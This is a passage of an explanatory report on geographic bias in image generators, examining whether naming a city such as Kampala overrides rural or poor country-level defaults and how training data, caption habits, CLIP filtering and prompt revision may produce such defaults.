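Poverty, disrepair and road surface have figures behind them. The claim that country-level prompts produce rural scenes doesn't, at least in these studies.

*GeoDiv* had no background question about whether a scene was rural or urban. Basu and colleagues describe a "strong rural bias" in the Nigerian houses from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3, but only from their own reading of a small set of sample images. They contrast these with real photographs of Nigerian houses, which show a balance of rural, suburban and urban places.

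Their description is plausible, because it would be surprising to find dirt roads behind 77% of Nigerian cars if most of the pictures showed city centres. But a dirt road could be in a village, a small town or on the edge of Lagos, and we can't tell which from the percentage.

Empty scenes are also a poor clue to whether a setting is rural. Most backgrounds in *GeoDiv* were quiet, with few people or vehicles, whatever the country or model. The models tend to leave streets empty in pictures of Japan too, so a deserted road in a picture of Nigeria doesn't necessarily mean the scene is in the countryside.

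Building density comes closest to a measure of setting. Basu and colleagues highlight how often backgrounds were dense for India and the United Arab Emirates, but not for Nigeria. They released the answers for every combination of country, object and model, so anyone could look up how often Nigerian backgrounds were sparse. Sparseness would still be an indirect measure, because a wealthy suburb can be as sparse as a village.

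*GeoDiv* did not measure how poor images of Uganda look. The only African countries it audited were Egypt and Nigeria, and their results differed considerably. Egypt had the most varied images of all 16 countries, while Nigeria was among the three that looked poorest. Neither result can replace a test of "a house in Uganda".

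## Does naming a city change the picture?

Naming a city usually changes the picture, at least for American cities, where researchers have tested this most thoroughly. Nobody appears to have published a large test of whether naming a capital in Africa, South Asia or Latin America produces an urban or a rural scene. Besides the three images of Kampala, the evidence includes a news investigation, a few individual examples and an academic study that measured how closely generated images of world cities resembled search results.

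A city-level prompt can turn out in four ways:

| Outcome | What "a street in Kampala" would show |
|---|---|
| The model recognises the city | Steep streets, minibus taxis and motorcycle taxis that a resident would accept as Kampala |
| The model shows a generic city | Towers, traffic and shopfronts that could be almost anywhere |
| The model falls back on the country's default | The same scene as "a street in Uganda", which might be a village |
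| The model confuses the name | Buildings from another place with the same or a similar name |

The outcomes can mix, so a picture might combine a city's traffic and high-rises with the disrepair that the model associates with the country. Some outcomes are also hard to tell apart. Usually only someone who knows Kampala can distinguish it from a generic African city, and only a comparison with images for "Uganda" can show that the city's name made no difference.

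### American states and their capitals

The most thorough city-level test is *AI's Blind Spots*, by Ciro Beneduce, Massimiliano Luca and Bruno Lepri. They used two open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-schnell, a faster relative of the FLUX.1 model tested in *GeoDiv*. Each prompt asked for a photorealistic "street-view photo" of one of the 50 US states, one of the 50 state capitals or simply "USA". Each model generated 150 images for each of the 101 prompts, a total of 15,150 per model.

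To compare places, the researchers used a neural network to convert each picture into numbers that capture its content and layout. They then calculated a distance between the images of one place and those of another. A smaller distance means the two sets look more alike.

Images generated from state names differed by region. In FLUX.1-schnell, Arizona, Nevada, New Mexico and Utah formed a desert group, seven mountain and north-western states, including Alaska and Colorado, formed another, and Hawaii was in a group of its own. The groups in Stable Diffusion 3.5 were slightly different, with California among the desert states. Among the capitals, the large cities of Atlanta, Austin, Indianapolis and Oklahoma City were in the same group in both models.

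With the bare prompt "USA", both models showed little of this variety and mostly produced dense urban streets. In FLUX.1-schnell, the closest state to "USA" was New Jersey, at a distance of 332, and the farthest was Hawaii, at 2,595. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the distances ran from 414 for Illinois to 3,353 for Arizona.

Beneduce and colleagues call the result a metropolitan stereotype, but their full rankings suggest that the default is less tied to big cities. In both models, "USA" was closer to Mississippi, one of the more rural states, than to California, one of the most urban. The default seems to be a built-up street in the eastern or central United States, which might as easily be in a medium-sized city as in New York. The prompt's wording also contributed, because the researchers chose "street-view" to encourage pictures with roads and buildings.

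The distances measure how similar two sets of pictures look, but not whether either set is accurate, and no residents rated the images. The study also covers only one country, which people photograph heavily. The researchers suggest that the problems may be worse for less visible countries, but they did not test any.

### Why the American default is the opposite of the Ugandan one

For the United States, the country's name produced a city, and deserts, mountains and small towns appeared only when the prompt used more specific names. The Ugandan raters, by contrast, complained that even a city's name produced the countryside. The model depicts both countries narrowly, defaulting to urban scenes for the United States and apparently to rural ones for Uganda.

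Because of this difference, ignoring the city's name is a mistake that is easy to see in images of one country and almost invisible in images of the other. If a model ignored "Boston" and drew its usual American street, the picture would still show a city, and few people would complain. If it ignored "Kampala" and drew its usual Ugandan scene, the picture might show a village. Plausible pictures of Boston are therefore weak evidence that a model has recognised the name. This may also explain why the South Korean raters in Kiden and colleagues' study did not object to the setting in the images of Songdo.

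Better evidence comes from states whose default landscape is far from the urban "USA" picture. If the name of the capital makes the images more like "USA", it has probably made them more urban. The rankings in *AI's Blind Spots* allow this comparison:

| State and capital | FLUX.1-schnell: state | FLUX.1-schnell: capital | Stable Diffusion 3.5: state | Stable Diffusion 3.5: capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
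| Utah, Salt Lake City | 1,813 | 768 | 2,713 | 1,389 |
| Colorado, Denver | 1,543 | 832 | 2,611 | 1,101 |
| Hawaii, Honolulu | 2,595 | 1,757 | 3,140 | 1,559 |
| Arizona, Phoenix | 1,971 | 1,543 | 3,353 | 1,797 |
| Alaska, Juneau | 2,143 | 1,654 | 2,994 | 2,607 |
| New Mexico, Santa Fe | 1,700 | 1,702 | 2,342 | 2,284 |

Naming Salt Lake City instead of Utah cut the distance from "USA" by about half or more in both models, and naming Denver instead of Colorado had a similar effect. Naming Kampala instead of Uganda should do the same if the model recognises the capital. Some of the drop is expected, since the capitals of states far from "USA" have plenty of room to be closer. Even so, the pictures clearly changed when the prompt named the city.

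Naming Santa Fe barely changed the images. The city is known for low adobe buildings, which are also the popular image of New Mexico, so a small change could be correct. An auditor who finds that generated images of a capital look like those of its country therefore still has to check whether the real places look alike.

### Confusing a city with another place

The prompts in *AI's Blind Spots* named each capital without its state or country. FLUX.1-schnell misread four of the names: Frankfort in Kentucky, Montpelier in Vermont, Pierre in South Dakota and Dover in Delaware. The images of the first three resembled one another because they all showed European-looking architecture. Frankfort is one letter away from Frankfurt in Germany, and Montpelier from Montpellier in France.

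Stable Diffusion 3.5 had trouble with Pierre and Dover too, as well as Bismarck in North Dakota and Olympia in Washington State. It showed Olympia with buildings in an ancient Greek style. But its images of Frankfort clustered with those of other small American capitals, such as Augusta and Concord. The same name can therefore cause errors in one model but not in another.

Image generators seem to get a small city wrong mainly when its name is more strongly associated with somewhere else. Beneduce and colleagues describe the problem as one of small capitals, but size can't be the whole explanation, because both models produced plausible images of Juneau, whose population is close to Frankfort's. Juneau's name is unusual, so there is no better-known place for a model to confuse it with.

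The name of a large city might also be misread. Saint Paul, Minnesota, has about 300,000 people, but it was among the six capitals farthest from "USA" in both models, while Minnesota was among the four closest states. The researchers don't count Saint Paul as misread, but it shares its name with a saint and many churches, which may have influenced the pictures.

The Kampala images are unlikely to come from confusion with another place, since no better-known place shares the name. Such confusion could affect other capitals, like Georgetown in Guyana or Victoria in Seychelles. Adding the country's name to the prompt would remove the ambiguity, but that name may itself make rural scenes more likely, so a careful test would try prompts with and without it.

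### When a town comes out generic

Junghwan Kim, a geographer at Virginia Tech, asked DALL·E 2 for a picture of Blacksburg, the Virginia college town where the university is based. The result looked generic, while the images of Richmond, Virginia Beach and Washington, D.C. were much more recognisable. To test this difference, Kim and colleagues asked 129 people how realistic the images of the four places looked and how well they captured each place's identity, in a study published in *Technology in Society* (Virginia Tech, 2026).

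The images covered the five elements that the planner Kevin Lynch used to describe how people picture a city: landmarks, districts, paths such as streets, edges such as waterfronts, and nodes such as squares and junctions. According to ScienceBlog's *Small Towns Are Vanishing From AI's Imagination*, the researchers combined the two ratings into a score from 2 to 10. Blacksburg's landmarks averaged 5.0, compared with 7.07 for the three larger cities. Scores for the other four elements differed little.

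DALL·E 2 got Blacksburg's general setting roughly right, with mountains and green spaces, but it got the details wrong. The university buildings lacked Hokie Stone, the local stone used across the campus, and one image seemed to include a lake that doesn't exist. The model had apparently learned what a college town in the hills looks like, but not much about Blacksburg itself.

That is a milder failure than the one reported for Kampala, where the Ugandan raters said the images showed the wrong kind of place, not that a landmark was missing. The Blacksburg scores for streets and districts, which come closest to measuring the setting, showed no clear disadvantage for the small town. If that result held in other countries, a model with little information about Kampala should still have drawn some sort of city.

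The landmark gap may also partly reflect who rated the images. The researchers recruited largely through Virginia Tech, so many participants probably knew Blacksburg better than Washington. People who had lived in Blacksburg for five years or more rated its images lower than newer residents did. Local knowledge may therefore have lowered Blacksburg's scores relative to Washington's. The study would have been stronger if equally experienced residents had rated each place.

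Kim told the radio station WMRA that the model typically did worse for low-density, rural and low-income areas (*AI may have limitations when illustrating smaller, rural cities*, 2026). That may be true, but a comparison of one small town with three cities can't separate the effects of size, density and income. DALL·E 2 is also an old model, and newer ones may depict Blacksburg more accurately.

In *Mapping the City Through the Lens of Language Models*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had ten open language models rate anonymised profiles of real urban centres. The models tended to give higher ratings to places that were larger, faster-growing, denser and better supplied with infrastructure. The study used text rather than images, but many image products use language models to rewrite prompts. If such a model knew only that Kampala was a city, it would presumably describe somewhere large and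 built-up. A village scene is more likely to come from associations with Uganda or with Africa in general.

### What if the prompt asks for a city but doesn't name one?

*Generative AI May Prefer to Present National-level Characteristics of Cities* (Ye, 2023) tested Wenxin Yige, an image generator from the Chinese company Baidu. The prompts specified a country and asked for street views of its cities, which ruled out villages without naming a particular city. Ye generated 100 images for each of 25 countries.

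Ye first had to establish what the generator itself associated with development. Wenxin produced 500 images each of "economically underdeveloped", "economically developed", "traditional" and "modern" cities. Its underdeveloped cities had disorderly streets and run-down buildings, and its modern ones had high-rises. Ye used these pictures to train two image classifiers, one to sort underdeveloped cities from developed ones and the other to sort traditional from modern. Both were right about 90% of the time on images held back from training. Ye then ran them on the street views from the 25 countries:

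| Countries | Share classified as developed | Share or majority for "modern" |
|---|---|---|
| North America and Oceania (developed countries) | Over 80% | A large share modern |
| Europe (developed countries) | Over 80% | Mostly traditional |
| China and Japan | 75–80% | 30–40% modern |
| Latin America | 50–75% | Mostly traditional |
| Other Asian countries and Africa | Under 50% | Under 50% modern |

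The countries clustered by continent, even though cities differ greatly within each country. Mexico, India and Thailand, all in the sample, have many skyscrapers. Images prompted with the word "city" showed a street for every country, but the street usually looked poor or old-fashioned for African and most Asian countries.

If anything, the classifier made these countries look too developed. In a final check on 100 images, it labelled 7 of the 50 underdeveloped cities as developed and made no mistakes in the other direction. A bigger weakness is that it had only two categories, both defined by Wenxin's own pictures, so it couldn't show how the generated streets compared with real ones.

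Ye's results are now mainly of historical interest because they describe one generator from 2023, but they illustrate how a generator's default image of a country can persist in an urban scene. The image may show a city, as the prompt requires, but a run-down one.

### Capitals in Africa, Asia and Latin America

Researchers have tested some capitals in these regions, but they did not check whether the images showed rural or poor scenes. They used DALL·E 2 to generate 20 street scenes for each of 64 cities, including Cairo, Delhi, Bogotá and Mexico City, and measured how closely the results resembled pictures from a Google image search. Cairo's images were among the most distinctive. But the researchers generated none for Egypt as a whole, so it is unclear whether those images reflected Cairo specifically or how the model usually depicts Egypt.

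Journalists at Rest of World examined street scenes more directly in a 2023 investigation of the image generator Midjourney. They used the prompt "a street in" followed by the capital of China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria or the United States, and generated 100 images for each city, far more than the three images of Kampala.

Generated street scenes of Jakarta often had modern skyscrapers in the background. For houses in Indonesia, the same generator mostly produced steep A-frame homes surrounded by palm trees. Comparing streets with houses isn't exact, but it gives the best published sign that naming a capital outside the rich world can make a generator show a city instead of the village-like scenes it defaults to for the country.

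The images of New Delhi were also urban, but they often showed air pollution and rubbish in the streets, and one appeared to show a riot. Naming a city can thus remove the countryside from a picture without removing signs of poverty or disorder. Almost every image of Beijing included red paper lanterns, which suggests that a symbol of the country had replaced details of the city.

The article gives no results for the streets of Abuja, Nigeria's capital, which would have been the most useful comparison with Kampala. It reports only a country-level result for Nigerian buildings, that most of the houses looked run-down. It doesn't describe the images of Mexico City either. The journalists described what the street images showed with words like "often" and "commonly", without giving counts.

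Among African capitals, the main counterexample to Kampala is Nairobi. In 2022 the architecture website ArchDaily published a picture with skyscrapers, generated from a prompt that named the Kenyan capital. Image generators therefore don't always turn African capitals into villages, but a single example from an early generation of models can't show how often naming Nairobi produced skyscrapers.

A single example from Latin America is even less informative. The design magazine Dezeen published a Midjourney image of Rio de Janeiro that showed ageing but well-kept apartment blocks covered in vegetation. Rio isn't Brazil's capital, and the prompt had asked for concrete social housing, trees and children playing. So much of the scene came from the prompt that the image is weak evidence of how Midjourney depicts Rio by default.

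### Does fame matter more than being a capital?

Being a capital doesn't seem to help much by itself. Frankfort and Pierre are both capitals, and models still drew them as European towns. Virginia Beach isn't a capital, but it was in a group of larger cities, including Richmond and Washington, whose landmarks scored well on average. The published average doesn't show how Virginia Beach scored individually. A more promising explanation is that naming a city helps when the model has seen many pictures associated with that name. The landmark-filled images of Vienna that Liu and colleagues collected fit this explanation, as do the skyscrapers of Jakarta.

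Nairobi appears to have far more photos online than Kampala. *Flickr Africa* (2023) searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for the names of African countries plus the word "people", and recorded where the photos were taken. In the results for Kenya, the most common city was Nairobi, with 7,893 photos. In those for Uganda, it was Entebbe, the town with the main international airport, with 2,501. Kampala therefore had at most 2,501 photos, less than a third of Nairobi's total. The searches used country names, though, so they may have missed photos labelled only "Kampala".

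Fame can't be the whole explanation either. Juneau is not very famous, but both models drew it plausibly. ScienceBlog mentions earlier research in which generated images matched people's perceptions of Brussels and Amsterdam better than their perceptions of Tokyo and Seoul. Tokyo is far larger than Brussels and at least as well known. Perhaps models depict European cities better because more of their training images have captions in European languages, or perhaps a vast and varied city is harder to represent in one picture.

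The share of a country's photos that come from its capital may also matter. In the Flickr search, Asmara accounted for 60% of the photos for Eritrea, while Nairobi accounted for only 15% of those for Kenya. But Asmara had just 1,750 photos. If recognition depends on the number of photos, a model should recognise Nairobi more reliably than Asmara. If the capital's share matters too, even a prompt that names only Eritrea might tend to produce a city scene.

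Nobody seems to have tested either prediction, and comparing capitals in different countries would be hard to do fairly because famous cities are often bigger and richer and may really have more skyscrapers. It would be better to compare a capital with a better-known city in the same country, such as Abuja with Lagos, Brasília with Rio de Janeiro, or Dodoma with Dar es Salaam. If fame matters more than capital status, prompts for Lagos should produce Nigeria's default rural or low-income scenes less often than prompts for Abuja.

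## How could training data link a place name to rural and poor scenes?

An image generator learns what "Uganda" looks like mainly from pictures whose captions contain the word. A rural or poor default could therefore come from a shortage of pictures, from the people who take and caption them, or from the filters developers use to clean a dataset. Nearly all the evidence concerns countries rather than capitals. Google has not released Gemini's training pictures, so the evidence comes from open datasets, not from the data behind the Kampala images.

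### Are there too few pictures?

In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) counted how often captions referred to each country in three collections of web images: Re-LAION, DataComp and Conceptual Captions. Re-LAION is a cleaned version of LAION, which supplied the training data for early versions of Stable Diffusion. For each of 20 common subjects, such as houses, roads and kitchens, the researchers sampled up to a million English captions. A language model picked out any place name and matched it to a country using a geographical database. About 91% of the countries it named were right when tested on 5,000 captions the researchers had labelled by hand.

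The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada account for 48% of the captions that name a place. South American countries account for 1.8% and African countries for 3.8%, though nearly a fifth of the world's people live in Africa.

A shortage of pictures is not the same as a surplus of villages. If the African pictures mostly showed countryside, Africa's share should be higher for landscapes than for buildings. In Re-LAION the pattern is mixed:

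| Subject | North America | Europe | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain | 46.3% | 27.2% | 5.7% |
| Apartment | 47.4% | 27.5% | 3.5% |
| House | 22.0% | 60.8% | 2.8% |
| Hill | 32.5% | 42.4% | 2.0% |
| Office | 44.6% | 25.0% | 2.0% |
| Kitchen | 57.2% | 25.8% | 1.7% |
| Lake | 59.1% | 22.7% | 1.3% |

Africa accounts for a larger share of the images of mountains than of houses, but a smaller share of the images of hills and lakes. These figures cover the whole continent, so many of the images of apartments may come from Cairo and Cape Town.

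Across the three datasets, countries with larger total economies tend to appear in more pictures (the correlation with GDP is 0.82). In Re-LAION, the correlation with GDP per person is only 0.22. Pictures of houses, which audits often examine, are an exception, as their number correlates only weakly with total GDP (0.28).

Scarcity can't be the whole explanation. India has a large economy and is one of the most frequent countries in Re-LAION, yet *GeoDiv* ranked its generated images among the poorest-looking. Basu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.3, which was trained on LAION images with English captions, tended to draw Indian cars as old and battered, while the real pictures of Indian cars in the dataset varied much more. This problem was much smaller for American cars. The comparison rests on looking at examples, not on a count of battered cars, but it suggests that the training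 data included plenty of Indian cars in better condition.

The researchers measured how much of the variety in real images the model reproduced. They generated 250 images for each subject and country and used two scores. Precision is the share of generated images that closely resemble some real image, and recall is the share of real images that closely resemble some generated one. Precision was moderate to high across continents, while recall was close to zero. The generated images looked realistic but covered only a small part of the dataset's variety. Some of the gap comes from the prompts, which gave only a subject and a country, whereas real captions often add details. Recall was also very low for well-photographed regions, so a shortage of pictures is unlikely to explain the narrow range.

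A shortage of training pictures may cause a different kind of error. The sample contained 30,818 pictures of American kitchens and 144 of Moroccan ones. The generated American kitchens looked nearly identical, while the Moroccan ones varied more, partly because some were outdoors and some weren't kitchens at all. A model with few examples of Moroccan kitchens seems to generate other things it associates with the country instead.

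More data helps with some of this. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained models to match images with text, using up to 100 billion pairs. With the same amount of computing, one model correctly identified the country of a household photo 41.7% of the time when trained on 100 billion pairs, up from 35.9% with 10 billion. But the models' accuracy at recognising objects was around 30 percentage points higher for rich homes than for poor ones, whether they were trained on 1, 10 or 100 billion pairs.

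There is strong evidence that African pictures are scarce in training data, but the evidence that this scarcity makes generated scenes rural or poor is weak, because a small collection could just as well consist of pictures of office blocks. Scarcity leaves fewer pictures to offset any bias in the collection, but the bias must have another cause.

### Who takes the pictures?

Photographs of many African countries come largely from visitors. In *Flickr Africa*, Naggita, LaChance and Xiang compared four African countries with European countries of similar population, using 2,000 photos from each country and the home locations in photographers' profiles. Foreigners took about 2.7 times as many of the photos as locals did in Sierra Leone, and more than four times as many in Djibouti. Locals took more than foreigners in Switzerland, Cyprus and Finland. This comparison did not include Uganda.

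The study's other counts also point to tourism. A search for "Namibia" found 63,312 photos taken in the country, against 20,149 for Nigeria, which has about 70 times as many people but far fewer safari visitors. In several countries the most photographed place was a tourist destination and not the capital:

| Country | Most photographed place | Share of the country's photos | Known for |
|---|---|---|---|
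| Zimbabwe | Victoria Falls | 44% | The waterfall |
| Rwanda | Musanze | 37% | Mountain gorillas nearby |
| Botswana | Kasane | 33% | Chobe National Park |
| Tanzania | Ngorongoro | 17% | Wildlife in a volcanic crater |

No single town dominates Flickr's photos of Uganda. Entebbe, the town with the most, had only 7.3% of them, the lowest share for a top town in any country listed. However, the location software may have understated large cities' shares. It listed Ikoyi, a district of Lagos, as the top "city" in Nigeria, and it could have divided Kampala among its suburbs too.

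The photos are also old. About 60% of those located for Uganda date from before February 2014, and only 2% from the two years to February 2022. Kampala has grown a great deal since then, so a model trained on these photos would show an outdated version of the city even if they had been a fair sample at the time.

The researchers looked for a rural lean and didn't find one, although all this makes one plausible. They expected foreign visitors to photograph more nature in Africa, and paid people to label the pictures from the eight countries. The labellers marked 63.7% of the African photos as nature, compared with 63.0% of the European ones. The nature label covered scenes outside towns and cities, so it is a fairly close measure of rural settings, but it can't separate a village from a town if labellers counted both as man-made.

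The wealth of the photographed areas does not consistently explain how poor a country looks in generated images either. The researchers matched photos to estimates of local wealth, divided into ten groups within each country. Only about 18% of the Ugandan photos came from the three richest groups, while a third came from the three poorest. For Nigeria, nearly half came from the three richest. If the location of Flickr photos determined how wealthy a country looks in generated images, Nigeria should look prosperous by its own standards, but in *GeoDiv* it was among the three poorest-looking countries.

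Flickr is only one source, and it may miss the most influential pictures. In *The elephant in the room*, Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024) argue that image generators have absorbed decades of stereotyped pictures of Africa from tourism, film and humanitarian campaigns. When they asked Midjourney for "doctors help children in Africa", one picture showed an elephant as the doctor. They also point to an airline that illustrated Ghana with a giraffe, an animal that doesn't live there. They say they needed less than a minute online to find a volunteering site that advertised "rural villages" in Kenya.

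Local people also supply such pictures. Alenichev and colleagues note that some African communities and organisations present themselves as "unspoiled" because that is what tourists and donors want to see. Replacing foreign photographers with local ones may therefore not remove the stereotype.

An analysis of 50 films made over a century found three common versions of Africa: a wilderness without towns, an exotic colonial city full of street markets, and a modern city of poverty, corruption and violence. Because two of these are urban, a model that learned from such images could make Kampala look poor and disorderly while still showing it as a city.

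Their article is a commentary and doesn't count the tourist or charity pictures in any training set, so the claim that these pictures shape generated images is reasonable but unmeasured. There is better evidence on who takes the photos, at least for a few countries, but it doesn't show that visitors photograph more rural scenes.

### Which pictures carry the country's name?

A collection of mostly urban photographs can still teach a model that a country is rural, if the captions of rural pictures name the country more often. Here is an invented example with 10,000 photographs from one country:

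| Setting | Photographs | Captions that name the country | Pictures linked to the country's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 7,000 | 10% | 700 |
| Rural | 3,000 | 60% | 1,800 |
| Total | 10,000 | 25% | 2,500 |

Urban scenes make up 70% of all the photographs, but 1,800 of the 2,500 photographs whose captions name the country (72%) are rural. A model trained on these captions will learn the country's name mostly from rural scenes, even though every photograph and caption is accurate.

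Captions might well differ in whether they name the country, because people write them for different readers. A visitor who posts a picture of a village for friends at home has reason to name the country, while an estate agent advertising to local buyers does not.

Basu and colleagues quote one caption that reads "Four Bedroom House In Ntinda For Rent". Ntinda is a suburb of Kampala, but the caption mentions neither Kampala nor Uganda. Another advertises a car for rent in Vadodara, a city in India, without naming the country. The researchers count these pictures under Uganda and India because they use a language model and a database to fill in the missing country. An image generator has to learn from the caption as written, so it may link the four-bedroom house to "Ntinda" and learn nothing from it about "Uganda".

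The same effect might explain the Indian cars. Many of the varied real pictures could have captions that name only an Indian city, while the prompt contained the word "India". The published counts combine captions that name a country with those that name only a town, so they can't confirm this explanation or rule it out.

In Re-LAION, 37% of the captions for houses, 67% for cars and 83% for kitchens name no place. A model must therefore learn how to depict a kitchen in Uganda from the minority of kitchen pictures whose captions name a place, or from pictures of other things in Uganda.

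Selective captioning could make rural scenes the default even if there were no shortage of urban photographs, but there is no direct measurement of this here. Someone could test it by comparing pictures whose captions contain "Uganda" with pictures whose captions name only a Ugandan town or suburb. Basu and colleagues have released their code, which could handle much of this comparison.

### What do the filters remove?

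Web captions are often useless, so developers filter the image-caption pairs they collect. A common method uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and texts into lists of numbers. The filter calculates the cosine similarity of each pair's two lists, which is an estimate of how well the text fits the picture, and discards pairs that score below a threshold. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) reports that the English part of LAION used a threshold of 0.28 and that DataComp kept the top 30% of pairs.

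When CLIP scores how well a photo matches a plain description, such as "This is a photo of a toilet", it gives lower scores to photos from poorer homes. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023) tested this on Dollar Street, a collection of about 38,000 photos of household items and activities from homes in 63 countries, which also records each household's income.

| Household income | Average CLIP score |
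|---|---|
| Poorest quarter of images | 0.233 |
| Lower middle | 0.250 |
| Upper middle | 0.257 |
| Richest quarter of images | 0.256 |

The differences in score are small, but a filter with a sharp threshold can turn them into large differences in what it keeps. Even the richest group's average falls below LAION's threshold, probably because real captions contain more detail than these test descriptions. We therefore can't use the scores to estimate what share of each group LAION would have removed.

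The simplest prediction is that such a filter removes poor scenes. The remaining pictures could then make a country look less poor than the unfiltered web does, which would work against the default this report is about.

Filtering with CLIP could also change which poor scenes remain in the training data. Nwatu and colleagues found that CLIP gave some low-income pictures high scores when they contained an object named in the description. For example, a photo for "get water" scored well if a lake or puddle was visible. CLIP had more trouble matching items that poor households had improvised, such as newspaper used as toilet paper. A filter might therefore keep a picture of a hut with the caption "hut" and discard an ordinary room in a poor city district. The poor scenes left in the dataset would then be fewer and more obviously poor.

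The filter's score depends on the caption as well as the picture. The test descriptions named objects, not countries. If CLIP associates "Uganda" with villages, a picture of a village captioned "Uganda" will score higher than a picture of an office block with the same caption, and the filter will keep the village picture. Hong and colleagues found signs of a similar effect for gender. For example, captions containing "technology" passed more often when they mentioned men than when they mentioned women. They didn't test rural and urban scenes.

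The researchers found that filtering changes which parts of the world a dataset shows. They applied DataComp's filter to 12.8 million image-caption pairs and measured how many passed. Pairs with English captions passed 48% of the time, compared with 30% overall. Websites with non-Western country domains lost a larger share of their pictures than Western ones, while stock-photo sites and American and British news sites kept far more than average. So the filter favours some of the sources through which outsiders see a country, though the study doesn't show what those sources' pictures of Africa contain.

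Wang and colleagues separated the effect of CLIP filtering from that of language. They compared a model trained on 5 billion English pairs that CLIP had selected with one trained on an unfiltered English sample of the same size. The first model did better on standard Western-centred tests and worse on tests of cultural diversity.

Many developers also keep only English captions. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) compared models trained on English captions with models trained on captions from around the world, translated into English. The English-only models recognised 62.4% of the objects in the richest homes and 29.9% of those in the poorest, a gap of 32.5 percentage points. With the translated captions, the gap fell to 27.4 points. The English-only models also mistook non-Western landmarks for Western ones, such as Tehran's Milad Tower for the CN Tower in Toronto.

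Language filtering explains the pattern better for some countries than for others. In Re-LAION, South America accounts for under 2% of English captions but 26% of Spanish ones, so an English-only dataset leaves out many pictures that South Americans captioned themselves. English is an official language in Uganda and Nigeria, and much of the local web there is in English. A filter that keeps only English captions should therefore remove a smaller share of local pictures in those countries than in Mozambique or Senegal.

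There is good evidence that filtering reduces the variety of places and households in a dataset, but it is unclear whether this makes image generators show more rural and poor scenes or fewer. Nwatu and colleagues, Pouget and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all tested models that recognise pictures rather than generate them. A model that fails to recognise a poor family's stove won't necessarily draw every stove as a poor family's, and it might draw stoves from richer homes instead.

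### Why might "Kampala" look like "Uganda"?

If few training captions contain a city's name, the model learns little about what that city looks like. "Kampala" and "Uganda" often occur together in text, so the network that encodes the prompt is likely to represent them in similar ways. When a prompt names Kampala, the image generator can then use what it learned about Uganda.

A formula from statistics shows why the number of captions matters. When data on a small group are thin, statisticians often combine them with data on the larger group it belongs to:

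estimated rural share = (n × city's rural share + k × country's rural share) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of captions that name the city, and k sets how heavily the country counts. Suppose that 5% of the pictures with "Kampala" in the caption are rural, that the figure for "Uganda" is 72%, as in the invented example, and that k is 1,000. The estimate is then 66% rural with 100 captions for Kampala, about 39% with 1,000, and 11% with 10,000. Image generators may behave in a broadly similar way, although they don't calculate this formula and k has no known value for them.

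A model might equally link "Kampala" to other names, since text about the city also describes it as a capital and mentions it alongside Nairobi and Kigali. If the model relied on those associations, it would generate a generic African city rather than a village. Which association has the most influence probably depends on the model.

*Where Do Images Come From?* counted captions only by country, while *AI's Blind Spots* compared generated images of American state capitals with those of their states. Neither study tested whether generated images of a city look more like those of its country when fewer captions name the city. A direct test would count the captions for many cities in an open dataset, generate images of each city and its country with a model trained on that dataset, and check whether the two sets are more alike for cities with fewer captions. It would also need real photographs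 for comparison, as the case of Santa Fe shows.

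## How could the model or the product override a city name?

A model may learn much less about Kampala than about Uganda from its training data, but later steps also affect what the user sees. A product can rewrite the prompt, and developers can use automatic scores to train a model or choose among its pictures. Guidance can exaggerate whatever the model associates with the prompt. The evidence is strongest for prompt revision, and almost all of it concerns countries rather than cities.

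### What does prompt revision add?

*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) collected the revised prompts that three commercial systems produced: DALL·E 3, GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Imagen 4. Its test set, WORLDVIEW, has 8,960 prompts in 15 languages, built from 280 everyday subjects such as "a living room" and "a lawyer". Each subject has one English version that names no place and 31 versions that each name a country or territory and are written in a language used there, so "a living room in Italy" is in Italian. None of the prompts names a city.

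For each subject, the researchers compared the revised prompt for a named country with the revised prompt for no country. Their score is 0 when the two have the same meaning and rises as they diverge. The United States had the lowest average in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom. So when a prompt named no country, the revision was closest to an American scene. Countries in the Middle East and North Africa scored near the top, but the highest score, 0.47, was for Finland. A high score isn't necessarily a fault, since a living room in Egypt should differ from an American one.

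The repeated vocabulary is more worrying. For the Swiss and Nordic versions, at least one of a country's ten most characteristic words, such as "snow" or "chalet", appeared in 77–96% of the revised prompts, even when the subject was advertising or politics. Egypt got pyramids and Mexico got sombreros. Some of the characteristic words describe the setting:

| Country in the prompt | Words that the revisions typically added |
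|---|---|
| China | "skyscraper" in all three systems |
| United States | "suburban" in all three, "skyscraper" in two |
| Australia | "outback" in all three |
| Hungary | "village" in two |
| Ukraine | "wheat" in all three, "thatch" in one |
| Cameroon | "tropical" and "vegetation" in all three, "mud" in one |

Cameroon is the only country in sub-Saharan Africa that WORLDVIEW covers. The three Cameroonian lists contain no urban words, and all of them include "Africa" or "African", so the revisions tended to add the continent to a prompt that already named the country. If a product did the same with Kampala, the image model would receive a general reference to Africa alongside the city's name. However, the Ugandan evaluator complained of thatched roofs, which appear in the Ukrainian lists and not in the Cameroonian ones.

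Revision can also introduce a city. DALL·E 3 turned "a person doing sports in Egypt" into a runner beside the Nile in Cairo, with the pyramids behind. GPT Image 1.5 placed "a party in Ukraine" in a courtyard and offered "city street or village" as alternatives. Urman and colleagues removed city names before counting words, so their lists can't show how often a revision moved a scene into a town. Anyone could count this from the revised prompts, which they have released.

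### Do the revisions change the picture?

A stereotype in a revised prompt might make no difference if the image model would have drawn the same thing anyway. To find out, Urman and colleagues took original prompts and GPT Image's revisions of them, and gave both to two open models that do no revision of their own, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. They kept all other settings the same. The test covered prompts in English for Australia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. A vision-language model then described every picture, and the researchers compared the words in the descriptions:

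| Country and image model | Word in the description | Original prompts | Revised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Flux 2 Dev | "desert" | 0% | 14.3% |
| United Kingdom, Flux 2 Dev | "jack" (as in Union Jack) | 11.7% | 39.8% |
| United States, Flux 2 Dev | "suburban" | 1.8% | 12.9% |
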